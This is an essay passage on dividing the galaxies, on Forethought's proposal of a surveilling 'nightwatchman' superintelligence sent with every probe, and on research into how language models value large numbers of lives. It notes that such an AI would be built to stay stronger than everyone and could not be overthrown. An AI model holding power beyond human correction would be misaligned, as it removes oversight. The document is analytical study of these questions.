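Some readers worried about what owners would do within the rules, especially that people across large regions would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful to a creed forever. Others replied that tolerance has worked better than most alternatives since the wars of religion, and that dogmas rarely stay the same for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years. This history is less reassuring than it sounds, because earlier believers had no AI that could prevent later generations from changing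 their beliefs.

Threats are more dangerous than any of these. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever he does, he ends up worse off than if she had never existed, which can't happen in an ordinary trade. Even a few threats, if carried out, could ruin the future on views that weigh suffering heavily. If one galaxy of misery cancels a thousand good ones, threats carried out in 0.1% of the galaxies cancel the good in all the rest. Even if nobody carries out a threat, resources would flow towards those most willing to make them. The obvious remedy is a law against threats, but Forethought isn't sure all parties would accept one, or that it would remain effective.

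### A nightwatchman on every probe

Any law or contract between galaxies has to work without ordinary policing, because the distances are too great. Forethought imagines that Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl in return. From outside, a computer running hedonium looks much like one running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats and Earl somehow finds out, the news will have taken 2 million years to reach him, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

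The proposed solution is to send a superintelligent AI with every probe to another star, to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought takes the idea from a passing remark in the *AI 2040* space supplement. The name "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people's property, contracts and safety. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already made a proposal under nearly the same name, and its author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking along similar lines in 2022.

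The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its star system by watching heavy industry and making sure that any new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere with it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and the launch didn't break rules against wasteful racing. It would also inspect how people used their computers. Earl and Andy could ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce their contract, and the system might collect taxes for shared purposes such as defence against aliens.

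Its main purpose is to prevent three harms that one rogue star system could do to everyone else. The first settlers could use up resources in a race for more. Someone could create suffering on an enormous scale, and if defence is easier than attack in space, nobody outside could stop it. Someone might also destroy everything within reach, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. Forethought considers disaster statistically inevitable without enforcement. With 10²² stars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of each system going rogue, we should expect 10 billion rogue systems.

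By the same arithmetic, if we are to expect fewer than one failure among 10²² nightwatchmen, each must have less than a 1 in 10²² chance of failing. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability is impossible today, but thinks that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct might eventually provide it.

If all the nightwatchmen share one design, a single flaw affects every settled system at once. Using several designs reduces that risk but makes it likelier that at least one of them is flawed. Suppose that each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen are defective. With a hundred designs, that is practically impossible, but there is a 63% chance that some nightwatchmen are defective, and one may be enough to cause a total failure if vacuum decay is possible. Which risk is worse therefore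 depends on whether vacuum decay is possible, which nobody knows yet.

Forethought also concedes that the proposal would lock in a code of rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while rogues will get around one that is too narrow and rewrite one that is too easy to change. The plan is to decide on the rules only after long reflection, and to let legitimate authorities send out revisions. But because the universe is expanding, an update sent from Earth a billion years from now will never arrive in roughly 3 billion of the galaxies that probes could reach if they left today. The code that probes carry to those galaxies would have to be nearly right from the start.

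The surveillance would be extensive, perhaps covering every large factory in every system, and some people would think that this alone made the future less valuable. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once expansion has cut the galaxies off from one another, since a disaster in one could no longer spread. Most lives might come after that point and be free of surveillance. But the nightwatchmen would no longer be preventing torture, so anyone whose main worry is suffering has a reason to keep them running for ever.

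Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if designers couldn't guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. A government that can detect plots to build superweapons can also detect dissidents. On Earth, people have sometimes overthrown governments that abused such powers, but settlers could not overthrow a superintelligence built to remain stronger than everyone around it.

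## What language models do with large moral quantities

If AI systems are going to advise on how to divide the cosmos, or protect the resulting division, it matters how they respond when a number in a moral question grows. Language models, which are trained to predict human writing and then trained further in how to answer people, are the easiest AI systems to question. Researchers have measured how these models rate and choose between amounts of money, numbers of workers and numbers of lives, but the numbers have been far smaller than those involved in dividing galaxies.

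### A problem at work

An early informal test, *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The prompt described a company with a problem that makes each affected employee lose a day of work a week. It asked for a quick "gut" reaction on what percentage of revenue the company might reasonably spend on the problem. The author varied the share of the workforce affected and started a new chat for each question.

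The suggested spending rose less than proportionally with the share, and didn't rise above 25%. Asking the model to write out its reasoning made the answers more erratic but didn't remove this insensitivity to quantity. When the author changed the problem so that affected employees couldn't work at all, which is about five times as bad, the answers hardly changed. The insensitivity disappeared when the author asked all the questions in one chat. People also respond more to quantity when they see several quantities side by side.

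The test was rough, by the author's own account, and covered only one old model. It also provides little evidence about morality, since a company may have good reasons not to spend ever more of its revenue on one problem. The author suggests that the model either inherited scope insensitivity from human writing or developed a useful shortcut of its own, but the test doesn't show which.

Newer models also depend on comparison when they rate amounts of money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had ten models rate outcomes worth between £0.20 and £12. The ratings grew roughly as a power of the amount, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37, so a sixtyfold increase in money multiplied the rating by between 1.04 and 4.5. Ratings were closer to proportional when the model could see its earlier ratings. A version about stock trading gave the same pattern. If the same curves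 held for 20 billion times as much money, the rating would rise by a factor of between 1.3 and about 6,500. This extrapolation is unreliable, but it illustrates how little we can learn about large amounts from a test with small ones.

### Choices between numbers of lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about how models value lives. The researchers gave models two outcomes at a time, such as saving a child from terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question ten times in each order because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

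They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and some random variation σ(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the difference in utility into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. In a set of 500 outcomes, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences between pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%. The choices of larger models generally fitted better and were less likely to go round in circles.

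To study quantity, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be people from a particular country. For each X they fitted the curve

U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b*

with separate values of *a* and *b*. The fit was often very good. However, they discarded any X for which the mean squared error exceeded 0.05, so the published exchange rates come only from cases where the logarithm worked.

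Two such curves give an exchange rate between the goods. The most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two curves have different slopes, the rate changes with the quantity. Suppose ten American lives match one Japanese life, but the Japanese curve is 10% steeper. Matching a billion Japanese lives then takes about 79 billion American ones. If the Japanese curve is instead 10% shallower, 1.3 billion are enough.

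### What the logarithm shows

The experiment infers utilities from how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o holds a logarithmic view of value, on which each doubling of lives saved adds the same amount. Suppose a model picks 20 lives over 10 in 90% of trials. If the random variation is the same for every outcome, a logarithmic curve means that it also picks 20 billion over 10 billion in 90% of trials. A model that assigned every life equal value, but distinguished numbers by their ratio, would produce the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues note that a consistent ranking fits any utility function that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

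Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by offering models gambles. A model that maximised the expected logarithm of lives saved would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss that saves 10,000 people on heads and one on tails. A model that valued lives linearly would strongly prefer the coin toss, which saves about 5,000 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that more capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. But their example is a 50% chance of $100, so we can't tell from it how a model would gamble with thousands of lives.

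*Alignment Revisited* (2025) comes closer. It includes a choice between a treatment that saves 100 people for certain and a risky one with a probability of one third, and rewords the certain option to see whether the model changes its choice. This tests sensitivity to wording. Finding the shape of the curve would also require varying the number of lives.

The same problem arises with time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls more and more slowly as the delay grows, and fit a constant yearly discount rate poorly. The researchers infer that such models place considerable weight on the future. The difference between the two curves might be modest over five years, but it is much larger over a billion. If money loses half its value in the first five years, one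 unit after a billion years is still worth 5×10⁻⁹ on a simple hyperbolic curve, but about 10^(−60,000,000) at a constant rate. A five-year test about money gives no reason to trust either figure for decisions about galaxies.

### Do the exchange rates survive rewording?

To check their results, Mazeika and colleagues measured the models' utilities in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

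A critic who reran the paper's code found that rewording the question mattered much more. The original question asked whether the model would prefer, for example, that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims are saved from terminal illness. The critic added that the people in the other group die. GPT-4o's exchange rates then fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The critic suspected that models had read the original question as asking which piece of news they would rather hear. The paper's first author replied that this was close to the intended meaning, and that the new wording describes different states of the world. He also said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and agreed that models don't have a single utility function.

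I think the critic is right about the headline. Most readers would take "trade ten lives for one" to mean letting ten people die to save one, and the original question wasn't about that. The strong correlations don't make the number reliable either. On a logarithmic curve, the exchange rate depends exponentially on differences in utility, so a shift in utility too small to affect the overall ranking of 500 outcomes can still change the rate severalfold.

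Later work gives further reasons for caution. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 family, and again reported very unequal rates. But repeating the method can't show whether the rates would hold if the question changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which evaluated surveys about cultural values, found that superficial changes, such as listing the answers in descending instead of ascending order, often shifted models' answers by more than the differences between human cultures.

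Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many answers unexplained, and naming a painting is still an answer rather than an action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities again and reported a gap between them and the models' behaviour.

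### Small groups and general principles

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared the moral judgments of 75 model configurations with people's, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The scenarios come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions. They vary nine factors, including the characters' age and species, whether they are obeying traffic law, and how many there are. Most models judged 10,000 scenarios, and those that reason at length judged 5,000.

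For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the model's choices on average. The nine estimates form a list, and the distance D between a model's list and the human one measures how far apart their judgments are. With S as the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, he found

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

with an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for about half the variation. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes a model roughly a thousand times larger. The exact form of the curve is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.47) and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. Models that reason at length were closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

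Only one of the nine factors concerns numbers, so a model's judgments can become more like people's overall while its response to numbers becomes less like theirs. The average effect of "more characters" also doesn't show whether saving five people counts for much more than saving two. For very large quantities, agreement with people isn't clearly desirable, because a model that perfectly matched the shoppers in the bird survey would hardly respond to quantity at all.

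In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 similar dilemmas with one to five people on each side. They used another model to sort the reasons models gave for their choices into those about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and those about duties or fairness. Every model gave more outcome-based reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Models tended to give reasons about duties when they reasoned before choosing, and reasons about outcomes when they explained a choice they had already made.

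Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They asked 15 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements from a psychological scale. Some statements are about impartial beneficence, helping others as much as possible however distant they are. The rest are about instrumental harm, hurting some people to help a larger number.

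| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The evidence on harm is strong, since ten of the eleven models with consistent answers endorsed it less than the public did. The conclusion about beneficence is mainly true of smaller models. GPT-4 endorsed beneficence about as much as the public, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed it less. All these models are now old. The benchmark's statements are relevant to distant galaxies, since someone who ignores distance on Earth might also ignore it in space, but the benchmark never tests whether answers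 change with the number of people.

### How large the numbers get

| Study | Task | Largest number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?* | Suggest spending on a workplace problem | No lives, only a share of one workforce |
| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* | Rate amounts of money | No lives, up to £12 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choose between outcomes | At least 600 |
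| *Alignment Revisited* | Choose between a certain and a risky treatment | At least 100 |
| Marraffini and colleagues | Rate agreement with statements | "Hundreds", in one of the scale's original statements |
| Takemoto | Choose whom a car should spare | 5, the limit in the original Moral Machine |
| Samway and colleagues | Choose whom to save and explain why | 5 |

If each of the 10²² stars within reach supported ten billion people, there would be 10³² people, about 29 powers of ten more than 600. The tests involving numbers of lives cover at most the first few powers of ten.

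A brief search found no papers that test language models on Pascal's mugging. Tests on population ethics or on dividing up space may exist, but the table includes none.

### Six models divide the universe

In *AI Roundtable*, from the AI vendor Opper, six models answered a question about how to distribute resources from the solar system to the most distant galaxies, then read one another's answers and could revise their own. The exchange gives some idea of what models propose, but it is an illustration rather than an experiment because Opper shows only one run of one question.

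All six models settled on local trusts run by superintelligent AI, because light travels too slowly for central government to work, but they disagreed about the shares. GPT-5.6 Sol's plan put 50% of usable energy into preservation and future options, 25% into equal basic incomes, 15% into public goods and 10% into competitive projects. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped its own plan for a single benevolent AI and adopted these percentages. Claude Fable 5 preferred equal shares with a tax on large holdings, and objected to permanently reserving half of every barren star system.

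A 50% reserve amounts to 10 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. The published answers give reasons for having a reserve, but none for making it 50% instead of 5% or 95%. Some apparent refinements also involve large, unstated choices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed adjusting shares by "external or subjective time" so that fast minds couldn't take everything, but the two measures give opposite results. If each mind gets a fixed amount of energy per second of *experience*, a mind that runs a thousand times faster gets a thousand times as much per year. Claude Fable 5 adopted this subjective-time version as an improvement.

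Claude Fable 5 also described settlement as a race, because roughly one galaxy becomes unreachable every year. Ord estimated about three a year but saw little reason to hurry. Claude Fable 5 added that the agreement among the six models increased its confidence. It probably shouldn't have, because the models learned from much the same text and their answers aren't independent. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow more capable, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause.

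### What a direct test would need

A direct test should cover the whole range, perhaps in powers of ten from one star to 10²². It should also check that the model can tell which number is larger when the numbers are written as words, digits and powers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a useful basic check of whether saving more members of the same group always gets a higher utility.

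The test should use gambles to find the shape of the curve. When the unit is a galaxy, two questions are enough to separate the linear, logarithmic and bounded functions compared earlier. The first offers a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 0.1% chance of all 20 billion, and the second raises the chance to 10%. The linear function favours both gambles, the logarithmic one only the second, and the bounded one neither. A model might also refuse a gamble because it avoids risk as such. To check, the experimenter can halve all the probabilities, so that the second question offers a 50% chance of one galaxy or a 5% chance of 20 billion. Halving them doesn't change the ranking under any of the three functions, so a model that switches isn't simply following one of them.

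Some changes in wording should preserve the meaning, for instance by giving shares instead of totals or spelling out what happens to the galaxies not chosen. Others should alter the meaning by changing only a few words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows why both kinds are necessary. People thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while the models disapproved of both. A model that ignores small changes in wording will look stable if none of the changes tested should affect its answer.

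A repartitioning test would ask a model about a hundred galaxies as one decision and then as a hundred separate decisions. Each version should state what already exists elsewhere, in case the model keeps a running total. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven leading models give for a whole agree with those they give for its parts. Consistency varied about 4.5-fold between models, and longer reasoning didn't explain the failures. A test about galaxies could make the same comparison, both in separate chats and in a single one.

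Each question needs many samples. With 20 answers, the estimate of a true 50% rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which would hide most effects of wording. About 400 answers per version are enough to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Twenty-three quantities make 253 pairs, so testing ten wordings of each pair with 400 answers per wording would require about a million short answers. Collecting that many is practical with a language model but not with a human volunteer.

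Finally, the test should record choices as well as opinions. Without mentioning moral philosophy, an experimenter could have the model plan a simulated settlement of galaxies over many steps, then compare the plan with what the model says it values. A second task could have the model divide a real charitable budget between projects of very different sizes. This would have real consequences, but at quantities people already know how to handle.

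## Whether a learned value settles choices at this scale

A test of this kind could show how a model chooses between one galaxy and a small chance of 20 billion, but not whether anything the model learned supports that choice over the opposite one. The same doubt applies to people, whose values also come from experience with far smaller numbers.

### Two rules that agree so far

Let n be the number of good lives and B a trillion (10¹²). A linear rule values these lives at v = n. A bounded rule values them at v = B(1 − e^(−n/B)), which never exceeds a trillion.

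| Lives | Linear value | Bounded value | Linear divided by bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00000000005 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 9.95×10⁹ | 1.005 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 6.3×10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 1,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

Even at ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, the two values differ by only half a percent. More lives are better on both rules, so someone's ranking of guaranteed outcomes never shows which rule she follows. Her choices between gambles could show it in principle. On the linear rule, a guaranteed population of 5 billion is exactly as good as a 50% chance of 10 billion and otherwise nobody. On the bounded rule, the chance has to be 50.125% for the two options to be equally good, and nobody's moral judgment is precise enough to detect that difference.

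With larger numbers, the rules rank the options in opposite orders. Suppose the choice is between 10¹² lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁰ lives. The gamble is a trillion times better under the linear rule, while the certain option is about 630,000 times better under the bounded one.

The ceiling also doesn't have to be a trillion lives. If people could judge the value of 10 billion lives to within 5%, they could rule out ceilings below about 10¹¹ lives, but no higher ones. The affectable universe might support 10³² people, so the ceilings that matter span 21 powers of ten. A 1% chance of 10³⁰ lives is better than 10²⁰ lives for certain if the ceiling is above roughly 10²², and worse if it is lower. It is hard to imagine how anyone could learn from experience whether her own ceiling is 10²¹ or 10²³.

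The argument has a general form, which philosophers call underdetermination:

1. A learned value comes from a limited set of cases.
2. Several rules fit those cases as closely as anyone can judge.
3. These rules rank the options differently at astronomical scale.
4. So the cases don't determine the ranking, and a learner that gives one anyway must have got it from something else.

Physicists face the same problem. For a car at motorway speed, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, but at 99.9% of the speed of light they differ by a factor of about 43. Physicists can choose between the formulas by accelerating a particle and measuring its energy, but nobody can fill a galaxy with people and measure how much good it did. The argument's importance therefore depends on the "something else" in the last step. If there is a good reason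 to prefer one rule, a learned value can still give definite guidance beyond the cases it was learned from.

### Silence, conflict and accident

A value can fail to guide a choice in three ways. One is that it ranks none of the options. A fisherman's respect for other people's nets is a real value, but it doesn't rank a galaxy of digital minds against an empty one. Preferences with gaps have this problem.

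The parts of a value may also conflict. Someone who cares about both how many people live and how well they live has two strong and opposite reactions to the choice between a trillion excellent lives and a quadrillion barely good ones, and she has no way to weigh one reaction against the other.

Or the ranking may be an accident. The learner gives a firm answer, but would have given a different one if she had seen the same examples in another order or if the question had been worded differently. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives seem to be an example, since they shrank severalfold when a critic reworded the question.

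Accidents are the hardest of these failures to notice, because a learner who has one feels no doubt, so someone has to compare several learners to find it. Developers could train a hundred copies of a network on the same text in different orders and ask each whether it prefers the gamble on 10³⁰ lives. If the copies split 60 to 40, the answer depends on the order of training. If they all agree, order isn't responsible, although the choice of text or the design of the network might be. Parents can't raise the same child repeatedly, so this kind of accident is almost impossible to detect in people.

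### Where the tracks divide

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, describes how this sort of accident might happen with the word "happiness". A child hears her father call a rich man with a loving family happy, and her mother call a prisoner in chronic pain sad. After enough examples she knows the word, but she can't learn from them whether happiness means being satisfied with life or feeling a lot of pleasant emotion, because the rich man has both and the prisoner has neither. If someone later asks her whether Finns, who rate their lives highly, are happier than Costa Ricans, who report more positive emotion, she will have an opinion anyway. Alexander guesses that it comes from random variation in her starting point. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean different things by it.

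He thinks moral theories work the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. He suggests that with unlimited power, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

The title refers to a fact about correlated traits. If grip strength and arm strength have a correlation of 0.9, people whose grip is five standard deviations above average have arms about 4.5 standard deviations above average. Arms that strong are still extraordinary, though about 12 times as common as a grip that strong. Alexander admits that moral theories diverge much more than this, since the believer considers a universe of drugged rats an abomination, not her second choice. He therefore switches to a map of the San Francisco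 area's trains, where several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. The map better illustrates the two rules in the table, which stay together up to ten billion lives and end up 18 powers of ten apart.

Alexander also finds this conflict in himself. His own morality amounts to following all the competing moral principles at once, so when they lead to different outcomes, every outcome appals him.

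*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated in ordinary lives too, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. It calls the correlation perfect, which is surely too strong, since a prisoner in pain may have neither. If the objection is even partly right, it favors learned values. When two things we care about compete every day, we have to trade one for the other, and decisions such as having children or training for a marathon show how we weigh them. Ordinary life teaches us least about considerations that have never competed in it, such as the number of lives and a distant ceiling on their value.

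### One missing part

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that values certain feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third mind makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible. *Complexity of value* compares the danger to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

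Some readers replied that boredom is just a good search strategy, so any very capable agent would have it. Yudkowsky had already answered that such an agent would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile. It could devote 20 galaxies, a billionth of the total, to looking for the best use of a galaxy and then repeat what it found in the other 19,999,999,980. He is probably right unless the agent has rivals or its surroundings keep changing, either of which would give it a reason to go on searching.

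The phone number analogy illustrates fragility but isn't evidence for it. Some goods can probably be a little scarce without ruining everything else, and Yudkowsky says that not every loss would be fatal. Boredom is still a useful example of what ordinary experience can and can't teach. Human writing is full of complaints about repetition, so a learner will easily learn that people don't want to live the same day forever. But it contains very little about whether two strangers who lead identical lives in different galaxies are repeating anything. A learner could acquire boredom exactly as humans have it and still not know whether to fill a second galaxy with a copy of the first.

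### What human writing adds

Language models and philosophers both learn from extraordinary cases as well as ordinary ones. Human text includes Parfit's populations of drab lives, Arrhenius's theorems, and a century of science fiction about galactic empires. In *Joe Carlsmith*, a podcast interview with the philosopher, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, notes that even GPT-4 could explain why nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips. This is a strong reply to the first step of the underdetermination argument, because anyone who has read the literature on population ethics has encountered arguments about 10³⁰ lives, even without any experience of populations that large.

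An argument can also give a reason to reject a rule when more cases can't. Someone who values each parcel of galaxies at the square root of its size may find nothing wrong with that rule in daily life. Once she sees that the total value depends on how the galaxies are grouped, she has a reason to drop the rule, whatever her feelings about galaxies.

But the literature contains serious arguments on both sides of the choice between the linear and bounded rules. The linear rule favours long shots that almost always fail, while the bounded rule makes a tiny risk matter more than an enormous benefit once things are going well. A learner who knows these arguments has conflicting guidance where she previously had none. If she adopts whichever view her reading defended more often, her answer is again an accident, because it depends on how many philosophers happened to publish on each side.

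Simplicity might break the tie between the bounded and linear rules. The bounded rule requires a ceiling, and there is no reason to set it at 10¹² rather than 10¹³. The linear rule needs no such number, so a learner that favors simple rules will choose it. This is probably the best available way to decide between them, but it leaves two difficulties.

Calling a value "linear" doesn't specify what to count. Among humans, the number of lives, the years people live and the years they experience all rise together, because nobody lives to 1,000 or thinks a thousand times faster than her neighbour. These quantities can diverge for digital minds, so two very simple rules, one that counts lives and one that counts years, can lead to different uses of the same energy.

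The other difficulty is that simplicity may not be a good guide here. Simple theories have done well in physics, where experiments could have refuted them, but they have no comparable record in ethics. The complexity thesis also holds that no small set of simple rules can summarise what people care about. If so, the simplest rule that fits ordinary cases may be simple because it leaves something out, perhaps one of the values whose loss worried Yudkowsky.

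Requiring consistency rules out circular preferences and totals that change with how things are grouped. It doesn't decide between the linear and bounded rules, because both are consistent. Arrhenius also showed that every consistent ranking of populations violates some condition that seems compelling.

### Verdicts that most views share

A learned value might at least settle some large choices, because nearly every view agrees about them. Creating 10²⁰ tormented minds for no benefit is wrong on both rules in the table once we count suffering as negative. It is also wrong on the total view, on critical-level views, and for anyone who thinks torture violates rights. The average view is a partial exception, since adding tormented minds raises the average if those already in the world are even worse off, but few people would accept that as a reason to create them.

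This agreement is valuable because cruel or careless rulers could create suffering on this scale, and so could an AI system that was indifferent to it. An adviser can refuse to help them without a theory of population ethics, whatever the shape of the value curve or the order in which she read her books.

The agreement ends when the suffering makes some good possible. If a thousand extra galaxies of happy people required one star system of misery, a linear utilitarian would probably accept. Someone who caps the value of goods and bads separately, with each reaching half its cap at a single star, would refuse, and so would someone who thinks that no gain justifies torture.

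Most views also count against seizing the galaxies irreversibly when there is no need to. Even on a linear view, a thousand years of deliberation is worth the tiny share of galaxies lost if it makes a good outcome slightly more likely. But people will disagree about whether there is a need. Someone who expects a rival to launch first, or expects her own values to lose ground in a long debate, will say that the need is obvious. Waiting also only postpones the choice between the trillion minds and the quadrillion.

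Humans have the same problem. No parliament or philosopher has experience of galaxies, so it would be unfair to reject an AI system's advice merely because it extrapolates. This matters when the alternative is a human committee, but it makes neither adviser's answer less arbitrary. Billions of people have had different upbringings, so the accidental influences on their values partly cancel out or at least show up as disagreement, whereas a million copies of one model share the same accidental influences. One advantage of a model is that developers can look for these influences by retraining it and varying the wording.

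### Whether reflection would close the gap

The gap may exist only because nobody has thought for long enough. On one popular view, you should value whatever you would value after ideal reflection with full information. Carlsmith has treated something like this as his best guess about ethics, but he sees serious problems with the word "ideal".

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being knows everything relevant and wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors. The alternative is a world of happy puppies. The being can't explain the appeal of the patterns to the present Carlsmith, beyond saying that they are a little like happiness and probably aren't conscious. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with this being if he went through the process that produced it. But he would also agree with a cult if he went through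 its brainwashing, so future agreement isn't enough to make the process a good one.

Someone therefore has to say which processes count. Carlsmith considers three ways to do it.

- **Full information.** We might pick out the ideal process by the facts it supplies. But facts don't determine how to weigh an elegant theory against a strong intuition, and the order in which someone learns them could change where she ends up. Carlsmith mentions a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal self read it?
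- **The process you favour now.** This exempts your present opinions about method from criticism, even though you may be torn about them or come to regret them.
- **The process you would favour after ideal reflection.** This is circular, and it excludes almost nothing, since a successful brainwashing also leaves its victim grateful for it.

Adding more checks doesn't settle the question either. If ten copies of Carlsmith think about it for a thousand years, a hundred copies might find a mistake the ten missed, and no number of copies is obviously enough.

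Reflection may still converge. Carlsmith allows that many different processes may lead to similar conclusions, and he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to maximising helium or eating bricks. He concludes that where these selves do disagree, a person has to create her values by choosing and can't simply discover them.

The experiments on reflection offer limited help, because they lasted minutes and gave mixed results. Reflection can clearly correct some inconsistencies caused by wording. Suppose someone would hurry to save three galaxies a year, but not when the same loss is described as a tiny fraction of the total. She only needs to notice that the two descriptions match. She can just as easily notice that the linear and bounded rules differ, but that doesn't tell her which rule is hers.

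In the discussion under *AI 2040*, several readers wanted to build a cautious version of coherent extrapolated volition into future institutions. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One reader's version acts only where many simulated runs of someone's reflection agree. Another worry was that a self who had thought for a thousand years might still seem alien. The proposed remedy was to ask what that later self would do if she were trying to help the present one.

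Suppose a hundred such runs all reject pointless torture, but 55 end with the linear rule and 45 with the bounded one. If the AI acted only where all the runs agreed, it would prevent the torture and do nothing about the gamble on 10³⁰ lives. This is much safer than acting on a random answer, but it doesn't settle how to divide the galaxies.

### Asking AI systems to do the philosophy

AI systems might reflect faster and better than we can. *AI 2040* relies on them to work out what counts as torture or slavery for a digital mind. One commenter argued that if the systems can solve those problems, they can presumably solve most of moral philosophy soon afterwards, so the delegates in the scenario should ask them what the ideal intergalactic civilisation looks like before negotiating a treaty. The commenter also noticed that the scenario never explains how the systems became good at philosophy,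 and seems to assume that superintelligence brings this ability automatically.

A co-author agreed that handing the problems to AI systems is basically the right move, and said the scenario spells out particular solutions only to give readers something concrete. The hope is that people will have many years with AI systems of roughly human ability and make progress on philosophical competence in that time. The co-author wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

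The central difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answers. According to *The Checklist*, people who defer to AI systems need assurance not only that the systems aren't badly misaligned, but also that they are competent at philosophy and really try on questions that are nearly impossible to check.

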